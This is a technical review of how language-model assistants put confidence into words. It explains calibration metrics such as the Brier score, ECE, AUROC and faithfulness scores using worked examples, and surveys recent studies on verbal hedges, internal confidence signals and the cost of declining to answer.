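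Another option is a published scale like Kent's, which assigns each word a fixed range. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that laypeople and healthcare professionals interpret reliably enough to form one. Petridis and colleagues list five terms that researchers consider suitable for such scales: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". They warn that interpretations of "possible" still vary more than those of any other common expression, so a scale should probably leave it out. The scale also has to reach the reader, whereas a range in brackets is already in the answer. A user who has never seen the scale will interpret "likely" as they always have.

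Models would have to follow the scale too. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants, using seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same term when they saw the same prediction again. But they didn't reliably give stronger terms to more probable events, and the subject of the prediction could affect the result. The models still had this problem when they were given the key statistics and didn't have to work them out from 100 sample values.

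Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also penalized models that left some of the seven terms unused, so the scores make the models look somewhat worse than their word choices alone would. Most of the models tested were also small, though GPT-5.4 was included. A developer who already has a reliable probability doesn't need a language model to choose the word, because ordinary software can look up 65% on the scale and insert "likely" every time.

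## How calibration is measured when confidence is put in words

If everyone agreed that "almost certainly" means 0.9 and "probably" means 0.7, checking an assistant's hedges would be no harder than checking a weather forecaster's percentages. But researchers use several scores for such checks, and different scores can rank the same two assistants differently.

In a hypothetical test, assistants A and B each diagnose ten laptops, and a technician then opens them all to check the diagnoses. A says "almost certainly" for five laptops and is right about four, and says "probably" for the other five and is right about three. B says "probably" for all ten and is right about seven, the same total as A.

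### Three scores for two assistants

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.7 adds 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.49, so B scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10, or 0.21. A scores (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49)/10, which is also 0.21.

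Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. 80% of A's "almost certainly" answers are right instead of 90%, and 60% of its "probably" answers are right instead of 70%, so its ECE is 0.10. B has only one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0.

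AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties)/(R × W)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A has 7 × 3, or 21, pairs. The right answer has the stronger hedge in eight of them, the hedges are the same in ten, and the wrong answer has the stronger hedge in three. Each tie counts as half, so A gets (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. All of B's pairs are ties, so B gets 0.50, the same as guessing.

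| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Assistant B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |

The rule for ties matters more for words than for numbers, because an assistant that reuses a few hedges produces many ties. The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) counts only wins. This makes little difference for probabilities with many decimal places, but it would give A a score of 0.38 and B a score of 0.

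B is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help the user decide which answers to doubt. A's hedges do, even though A is overconfident. A user with time to check only five of its diagnoses should choose the ones marked "probably", which include two of its three mistakes.

The Brier scores are equal because A's two differences from B cancel out. A standard formula, Murphy's decomposition, splits the score into three parts:

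Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is like ECE, but with each bin's difference squared. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the assistant is right, and is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for both. Reliability adds 0.01 to A's Brier score and resolution subtracts 0.01, while both terms are 0 for B. A could easily lower its score to 0.20 by using wording that meant 0.8 and 0.6 instead, but no change to the meaning of "probably" could improve B's.

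Real confidence scores show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of measuring confidence on 842 questions, only 28% of which the models answered correctly. The models' stated confidence had a very low ECE, largely because it stayed close to 28%. Agreement between repeated answers had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and therefore a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

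ECE doesn't show whether an assistant is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.10 for A and 0 for B. In this average, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if A's two hedges meant 0.5 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.62.

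An AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 can sound better than it is. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing wrong answers to 5% of all questions by withholding the least confident answers meant losing 52% of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it becomes small only at about 0.95. Yona et al. recommend plotting this whole trade-off instead of reporting a single ECE or AUROC.

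### Turning sentences into numbers

All three scores need a list of claims, each with one number attached, but assistants write paragraphs. The usual remedies, described in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are to treat differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer and to split long answers into separate claims.

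"It's probably the battery. The recall might cover it" contains two hedged claims and an unhedged assumption that there is a recall. If someone lists only the hedged claims, the assistant won't be penalized for inventing the recall. Adding "There is a recall" to the list as a third, unhedged claim would catch the mistake.

The next step is to find the hedges and decide which claims they apply to. To simplify this, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more. They then used a language model to pick out the hedges. In 300 samples they checked by hand, 97% of the hedges it found were correct, and it missed none. Ordinary answers are harder to analyze. "I think it might be the battery, though I'm not certain" has three hedges for one claim.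 "It's either the battery or the charger" expresses doubt without any of the usual words, and Yona and colleagues leave such cases out of their 2024 measure.

Each hedge then needs a number. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list three common ways to get one:

- Researchers can look the hedge up in a table of human ratings. This is simple and transparent, but the same word gets the same number in every context.
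- They can learn the number from a sample of the model's answers, for instance by giving "probably" the accuracy of the answers that contained it.
- They can ask another language model, acting as a judge, how confident the sentence sounds.

The second method can make a misleading assistant appear well calibrated. If an assistant's "almost certainly" answers are right half the time, the method assigns the phrase a value of 0.5, which matches the assistant's accuracy. A developer who wants to know how far to trust the phrase may find that value useful, but users will still take the phrase to mean 0.9. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that values learned this way stayed accurate on new questions from the same dataset but not on other datasets, because models changed how they used the hedges.

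Giving each phrase a single number also hides disagreement between readers. Suppose half of B's users hear "probably" as 0.6 and the other half hear it as 0.8. The average is 0.7, so B's ECE is still 0, although every user is wrong by 0.1. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) instead gives each phrase a distribution over the confidence scale and adapts ECE to match. In effect, half the weight of each of B's answers goes to 0.6 and half to 0.8. Accuracy is 0.7 at both points, so the ECE becomes 0.10, which matches each user's error.

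Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, apply the same idea to whole statements. They describe readers' impressions with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the scale from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more. They then score each answer by its Faithfulness Divergence:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

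The updated distribution adds 1 to α if the answer is right, or 1 to β if it is wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is high when readers agree that an answer sounds confident but the answer is wrong.

Yeh and colleagues argue that this penalty is better than a Brier score averaged over readers because it increases with agreement. That isn't obviously an advantage. If an answer is wrong and all readers interpret its wording as 0.8 confidence, their average squared error is 0.64. If half interpret it as 0.6 and half as 1, the average is 0.68, because the second group has a squared error of 1. Which case is worse depends on what users do with the answer. Despite its name, Faithfulness Divergence compares wording with the truth, not with the model's own confidence.

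### Three meanings of "calibration"

So far, "calibration" has meant agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Papers on language models also use the word for two other comparisons.

One is between stated confidence and the model's intrinsic confidence, or faithful expression. Yona and colleagues score a response like this:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/m) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

The sum covers the m claims in the response. For each claim A, dec(A) is its decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone, and conf(A) is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Suppose a reader takes "It's probably the battery" as 0.7 and "The recall might cover it" as 0.5, while the model's confidence is 0.6 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. Because the score is an average over claims, adding safe claims can raise it. If the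 assistant added eight remarks such as "Laptops contain a battery", each worded as firmly as the model's confidence warranted, the score would rise to 0.97 even though the two hedges that matter had not improved.

A model that is usually confident can also get a high average faithfulness score without ever hedging. If every answer sounds certain, dec(A) is always 1, and the model's average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues correct for this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average across the bins, so that low-confidence answers count as much as high-confidence ones. Under cMFG, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

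Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline cMFG score for wording that has nothing to do with the model's confidence, but only some such wording scores 0.5. A model that always sounded 50% sure would, on average, be 0.25 away from its intrinsic confidence, and would score 0.75, which is higher than the best score in their paper, 0.70. So a rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 could mean that a model has begun to match its hedges to its confidence, or just to hedge everything. Plotting decisiveness against confidence, as they also do, would show which.

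They prefer this comparison to one with accuracy for two reasons. If a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, calibration requires it to hedge them all equally, as B does, which makes the hedges useless. And if a model has high confidence in a conspiracy theory from its training data, calibration would require it to sound doubtful, which would misrepresent that confidence. The second reason is less persuasive from the user's side, because someone who asks about the conspiracy theory is better off if the model sounds doubtful.

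The other comparison is between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compute ECE and AUROC twice for the same answers, once with the model's confidence and once with how likely people think each answer is to be correct after reading it. The difference between the ECEs is the calibration gap, and the difference between the AUROCs is the discrimination gap. In one of their experiments, the AUROC was 0.75 for GPT-3.5's confidence and 0.59 for people's ratings, a discrimination gap of 0.16.

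The calibration gap can be zero even when users' confidence is far from the model's. Suppose a model is 60% confident, is right 70% of the time, and leaves its users 80% confident. Both ECEs are 0.10, so the gap is zero, although the users are 20 points more confident than the model. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the answer was to be correct, not how sure the model seemed. This measures something closer to the user's own belief than to perceived confidence as this report defines it, though most participants knew little about the questions and had to rely on the answer's wording. *ConfidenceBench* instead uses "calibration gap" to mean average confidence minus accuracy.

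### Estimating intrinsic confidence

Two of these comparisons depend on a figure for the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. Suppose the model assigns 0.48 to "A", for the battery, 0.32 to the other three letters together, and the remaining 0.20 to other words. Dividing 0.48 by 0.80, the total for the four letters, gives a confidence of 0.6. Terranova and colleagues use this method, as do Steyvers and colleagues.

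Measuring confidence by the probability of an answer doesn't work as well for free text, because the model spreads its probability over "It's the battery", "The battery is failing" and many other versions of the same answer. A low probability for one version may reflect doubt about the wording rather than the battery. Another method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Steyvers and colleagues used this method for short answers to trivia questions.

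Companies often don't disclose token probabilities, so many researchers instead ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers disagree, as in the earlier example of twenty new answers about the laptop. The result depends on what counts as disagreement. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions. If a model sometimes says that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and sometimes that he was born in Hawaii, a stricter test that required equivalent answers would make it look unsure of something it knows. But "It's a hardware fault" doesn't contradict "It's the battery" either, so under the looser test, a model that often gives the vaguer answer will seem more confident about the battery than it is.

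Sampling also adds noise. If a model would agree with its original answer 60% of the time in the long run, an estimate from twenty samples will be off by more than 10 percentage points about a quarter of the time. A faithfulness score includes this noise in the model's error, so even a model with perfect hedges would score below 1.

Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Developers usually train probes to predict whether answers are right, so a probe's output is partly an estimate of accuracy. Hu and colleagues make a distinction that applies to all these methods, between confidence in one answer and uncertainty, which is how widely the model's beliefs are spread over all the possible answers. A model that is 40% confident that the battery is at fault might put the other 60% on the charger or spread it over a dozen parts. Its uncertainty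 is much greater in the second case, though its confidence in the battery answer is the same.

Studies of which method works best have reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method performs best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the model's answers stay the same. A claim that an assistant's hedges are unfaithful is therefore stronger if it holds under more than one method.

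### Judging a model by its own use of words

The faithfulness score depends on how people hear a hedge. A model might use hedges in an unusual but consistent way, for example by saying "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident. People would misunderstand it, but someone who learned its habits could still read its confidence from its words. Liu and Cohan test for this with marker internal confidence, or MIC, which is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses a given hedge:

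MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

E is the hedge, S is the number of sentences that contain it, and the sum covers those sentences. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences, with confidence 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the MIC of "probably" is 0.7. Liu and Cohan calculate these values separately for each dataset and derive seven measures from them:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| ID-MAE | Average error when MICs predict the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset |
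| CD-MAE | The same error on a different dataset |
| M-AvgCV | How much the MIC of one hedge varies between datasets |
| D-AvgCV | How much the MICs of different hedges vary within a dataset |
| MRC | How well the ranking of hedges by MIC carries over from one dataset to another |
| MAC | How closely a hedge's MIC follows the model's accuracy across datasets |
| MCC | How closely a hedge's MIC follows the model's cMFG across datasets |

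The "CV" in two of the names stands for coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. These two measures should be interpreted together. A low M-AvgCV is good because it means that "probably" expresses about the same confidence everywhere. But a model that was 90% confident whenever it said "probably", "perhaps" or "almost certainly" would also have a low M-AvgCV. Its low D-AvgCV would show that its hedges don't distinguish between levels of confidence.

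Bare assertions can also distort the results. Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges to be ranked. Models tend to be more confident when they don't hedge, so it usually ranks near the top and makes the whole ranking look consistent. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models were fairly consistent about when to hedge, but much less so about which hedge to use.

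Rare hedges are also hard to measure, because the average for a hedge that appears only twice is almost arbitrary. Liu and Cohan drop any hedge that a model uses fewer than ten times on a dataset, and raising the minimum to 100 made little difference to their conclusions. But even a model that did well on all these measures would only be using its hedges consistently, and users would still have to learn what it means by each one, for example that "perhaps" means 90%.

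### How the scores can mislead

The size of the bins can greatly change an ECE. Suppose assistant C is right three times out of five when it says "almost certainly" and five times out of five when it says "probably". With one bin for each hedge, its ECE is 0.30. With a single bin covering everything from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0, even though C is less accurate when it expresses more confidence.

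Models that state percentages tend to repeat a few round numbers, so their measured calibration depends on where the bin edges fall. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a large multiple-choice test changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), this change raised Claude Sonnet 5's ECE from 0.075 to 0.156 and eliminated its large advantage over Jev, a model whose confidence values are spread more evenly and whose ECE stayed at about 0.155.

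The higher figure isn't necessarily the right one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the method as sorting the answers by confidence and cutting the list into equal groups, so answers with identical confidence can land in different groups. Depending on how B's ten answers are split into two groups of five, its ECE could be as low as 0.10 (four right answers in one group and three in the other) or as high as 0.30 (five and two), with no change in B's wording or accuracy.

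When an assistant uses a small set of hedges with fixed values, the simplest solution is to give each hedge its own bin. For scores that vary more smoothly, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *ConfidenceBench* also reports a smoothed ECE that has no bin edges.

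Small samples inflate ECE because it adds up absolute differences, so chance errors can't cancel. B's perfect score was partly luck. An assistant whose "probably" is right exactly 70% of the time in the long run would have an average ECE of about 0.11 on tests of ten questions, slightly worse than A's score, and about 0.01 on tests of a thousand. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this with repeated random subsets of a 771-question dataset on gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The second standard deviation is a little too low, because subsets of 500 from the same 771 questions overlap heavily. Verbal hedges make the problem worse, since a test with a thousand questions may contain only a dozen answers that say "possibly".

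The values assigned to the words matter just as much. If readers take "probably" to mean 0.8, B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, the same as A's original score. With Kent's value of 0.75 for "probable", it would be 0.05. AUROC is less sensitive to these values, because it changes only if the new ones alter the order of the hedges or create or break ties.

Language models used as judges make errors of their own. Yona and colleagues checked their judge by adding hedges to 100 answers, and its scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people read probability words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that the survey covers only 18 phrases. They collected human ratings of a much wider range of sentences and tested several methods against them. With GPT-5 as the judge, Yona and colleagues' prompt was typically off by about 17 points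 on a 100-point scale, and a simpler prompt by 14. A small model trained on human ratings was off by 7.

People disagree more than this test suggests. Tao and colleagues started with 10,000 expressions and five ratings of each, removed ratings that were far from the average for their confidence level, and kept only the 1,622 expressions that still had at least three ratings. This removed careless ratings, but probably also some from careful readers who understood a hedge differently. They acknowledge that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple."

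A judge that knows the right answer is a more serious problem. Belem and colleagues found that good models rated the same hedge about 7 points higher when the statement was true. Suppose a judge scores B's answers with that bias, giving "probably" 0.73 when the diagnosis is right and 0.66 when it is wrong. Every right answer then outranks every wrong one, and B's AUROC rises from 0.50 to a perfect 1, even though B used the same word every time and the difference in scores came entirely from the judge. Researchers can guard against this by replacing the claim with a neutral placeholder before the judge sees it.

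Answers without hedges need a number too, and many researchers treat them as certain or nearly so. If a bare assertion counts as 1, the ECE of an assistant that never hedges equals its error rate. An assistant that is right 95% of the time gets 0.05, which looks excellent, but its AUROC is 0.50. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about such deceptively low values. An assistant's ECE can also improve because it has learned more facts, with no change in how it expresses doubt. Readers may not treat a bare assertion as certain, and if they hear it as 0.95, the same assistant is perfectly calibrated.

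Finally, researchers have to decide what to do when an assistant declines to answer. Yona and colleagues exclude these cases, which made up 1% of responses with an ordinary prompt but 10% when the prompt asked models to express uncertainty, so they compare the prompts on slightly different sets of questions. Tao and colleagues exclude them from ECE but include them in AUROC with a confidence of 0. Suppose B declines ten more questions and the graders mark these as not correct. B's ECE is still 0, but its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The higher score is fair if B would have got those questions wrong, but it comes entirely from the refusals, because B still says "probably" in every answer it gives.

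## How closely assistants' hedges match their accuracy

In most of the models that researchers have tested, the same hedge goes with different levels of accuracy on different subjects. If a user notices that an assistant's "probably" is right about seven times in ten on laptop problems, that rate may not hold when they ask about a lease.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* reports how often seven models, including GPT-4o, were right when they used each hedge, on seven sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to medicine and law. Each hedge's accuracy on one part of a set predicted its accuracy on the rest of that set with an average error of 8 percentage points. On the other sets the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points from asking the models to state their confidence as a number. Answers with the same hedge tended to be right more often on sets where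 the model did better overall. An assistant will therefore be wrong more often on subjects it knows less about, without weakening its wording enough to reflect this.

Even the order of the hedges changed from one set to another. The rank correlation between sets, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same and 0 if the two orders were unrelated, averaged 0.21. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. More accurate models kept a more consistent order, but seven models are too few to predict with confidence what larger ones will do.

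Some of this could be ignorance rather than poor wording, since a model that is wrongly sure of an answer will naturally word it firmly. Liu and Cohan avoid the problem by comparing hedges with intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy, for 13 models on 11 datasets. Seven of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
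| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The errors measure how far a hedge's usual confidence was from the model's confidence in a particular sentence. The spread measures how much the hedges within a dataset differed from one another, as a share of their average.

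Gemini 3.1 Pro looks best on both kinds of error, but its hedges hardly differ from one another in confidence. If its average confidence was 0.8, a spread of 0.08 means a typical hedge was only about 0.06 away from that average. Liu and Cohan conclude that larger models use hedges more consistently but don't distinguish between them any better. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but GPT-5 fits it less well. Each of its hedges varied less across datasets than GPT-5 Nano's, yet its errors on other datasets were as large.

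The order of the hedges was more stable than in the older study, with correlations of at least 0.68 for most models, though much of that stability came from counting bare assertions as a kind of hedge. The models also had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so these results don't show how often they would have hedged without them.

### Hedges, percentages and repeated answers

Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring confidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. Having to hedge also seemed to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when models only chose an option and 0.28 when they also had to express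 their confidence in words.

The models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in their answers to four-option questions, which makes no sense because a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, and the differences between languages remained after allowing for accuracy.

When the researchers had some of the models answer freely instead of choosing from options, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49 against 0.54. Both errors are so large that neither measure would be much use.

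Newer models can give much more accurate percentages. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. These figures had an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet, and AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Using agreement with three further answers as the measure of confidence instead gave AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. Three answers allow only four levels of agreement, which puts repeated sampling at a disadvantage, but the models also repeated some mistakes. All three further answers agreed with the wrong one in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

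The high AUROCs are based on so few errors that one more, made with full confidence, could lower DeepSeek's to about 0.86. The questions were also easy for these models, which got more than 90% of them right.

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for a rating. In one version they asked how likely the answer was to be right. In another they asked how likely it was to be wrong and subtracted that rating from 100%. The new ratings differed from the original by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. If a company's software showed users only the answers rated above 80% and sent the rest to a technician, rewording one sentence of the prompt would change what happens to as many as 9% of answers. Some of the change in Sonnet's ratings may have been random, because the researchers couldn't control how much its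 output varied between calls.

The choice of method mattered even more for DeepSeek, which a study could have called well calibrated or underconfident depending on how it measured confidence. DeepSeek's accuracy was 91%, and the percentages it gave along with its answers were well calibrated. But when it was asked in a separate prompt whether each answer was true, its average confidence was only 78%.

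Meyer and colleagues also read every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and about a third weren't clear errors. One answer key said the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won ten Grand Slam titles, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Studies that rely on automatic marking may therefore exaggerate overconfidence, especially for models that make few real mistakes.

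### Finding words for a known probability

When a model uses "probably" wrongly, its probability estimate may be wrong, or the word may not match the estimate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested word choice separately by supplying the probabilities, as a hundred estimates for each event.

Most of the nine models tested did badly, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for giving stronger terms to higher probabilities. It always gave the same term for the same estimates, and its terms were on average within 8 points of the values experts assign to them. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. So at least one recent model can put a known probability into words very well. If GPT-5.4 uses "likely" when it should use "unlikely", it probably started from a wrong estimate.

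The models also had to describe how certain the estimates were, which depended on how closely the hundred values clustered. For example, a technician might put the chance of a bad battery at almost exactly 60%, or anywhere from 40% to 80%. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain".

This may be less of a failure than it looks, because the standard deviation of the estimates never exceeded about 7 points. The models had to distinguish fairly tight clusters from very tight ones, with no guidance on how tight a cluster should be to count as "highly certain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

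### Where the model's confidence goes

A small model's internal activity can predict its errors much better than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time but was right only 57% of the time, and its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.55). A probe reading the model's internal activity at the end of each answer reached 0.84. This comparison slightly favors the probe, because it was trained on 2,000 answers marked right or wrong and because 0.84 was the best result from six versions. But even the worst version, at 0.62, did better than the model's stated percentages.

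*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of such ratings in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a question and its own short answer, then asked how confident it was. The confidence signal appeared at the line break straight after the answer, before the model had processed the request, so the model did not work out its confidence only when asked.

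The model apparently forms a confidence estimate as it finishes the answer, stores it at that line break, and retrieves it when asked. When the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell. They also blocked the model from attending to various parts of the text as it produced its rating. Blocking the line break changed about a fifth of the ratings, while blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position.

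The signal stored at the line break contains more than the token probabilities. Activity there explained 38% of the variation in the model's ratings, while token probabilities explained 10%. Even so, the ratings were slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

In "It's probably the battery", the hedge comes before the diagnosis, so a signal that forms after the diagnosis would come too late to influence the hedge, unless the model had already settled on the battery, perhaps in written reasoning. An assistant might therefore do better to hedge after answering, as in "It's the battery, probably", though Kumaran and colleagues did not test this.

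Other work suggests that stated confidence and accuracy are partly separate inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes to predict each of them from the activity of Qwen2.5-7B before its training as an assistant. Both probes worked, but they used directions in the activity that were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Changing the activity so that one probe predicts higher accuracy therefore need not raise the confidence that the other predicts. Signals in different directions can still rise and fall together from one question to the next, so this result doesn't prove that confidence and accuracy are unrelated in practice.

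Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence ratings. They took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had rated highly and replaced each with the right answer. In some cases the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in the wrong one. The researchers compared the model's activity in the two versions and identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

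Overriding ten of these components cut Llama's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.02, but simply lowering every rating would also reduce an overconfident model's ECE. A gentler adjustment left a higher ECE (0.06) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), probably because it preserved more of the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied hedging words themselves by giving Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one. Asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. The model wrongly sounded certain in 14% of such puzzles when it answered in words, in 27% when it was allowed to say "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may overstate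 the model's overconfidence, because a model that has correctly worked out that the pencil could be in either the red or the blue box might reasonably give itself a 5 for that conclusion.

The model expressed certainty by default, and its use of "might" and "could" depended on a small group of features, patterns of activity that researchers extract with a separate tool. Suppressing 20 of these features made the model sound certain in puzzles where it had rightly hedged. Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain answers and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but changed only one of 241 overconfident ratings. If larger assistants work the same way, an unhedged answer like "It's the battery" may just mean that nothing triggered a hedge.

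That condition is very uncertain, because the models in these five studies have 3 to 27 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial assistants.

### The cost of declining to answer

Even if an assistant's hedges reported its confidence perfectly, they would still mix right and wrong answers, because the confidence itself doesn't separate the two very well. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROCs, which measure this separation, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One study averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In others, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies. These models are several generations older than the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

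An assistant with an AUROC in this range loses many right answers if it avoids errors by declining to answer. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that lost 52% of its right answers when it cut its errors from 25% of questions to 5%. On a thousand questions, it would go from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones to 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 refusals. About one in eight of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

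Companies are usually unwilling to give up right answers to reduce errors. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors did so by declining often, which also reduced their number of right answers. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognizing which facts they don't know.

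Yona and colleagues also conjecture that this kind of recognition is inherently difficult, citing probes for truth that fail on new topics and errors that models make with high confidence. Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.93 on easy trivia, which seems to be evidence against this, but Yona and colleagues are mostly concerned with obscure facts, such as which US station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

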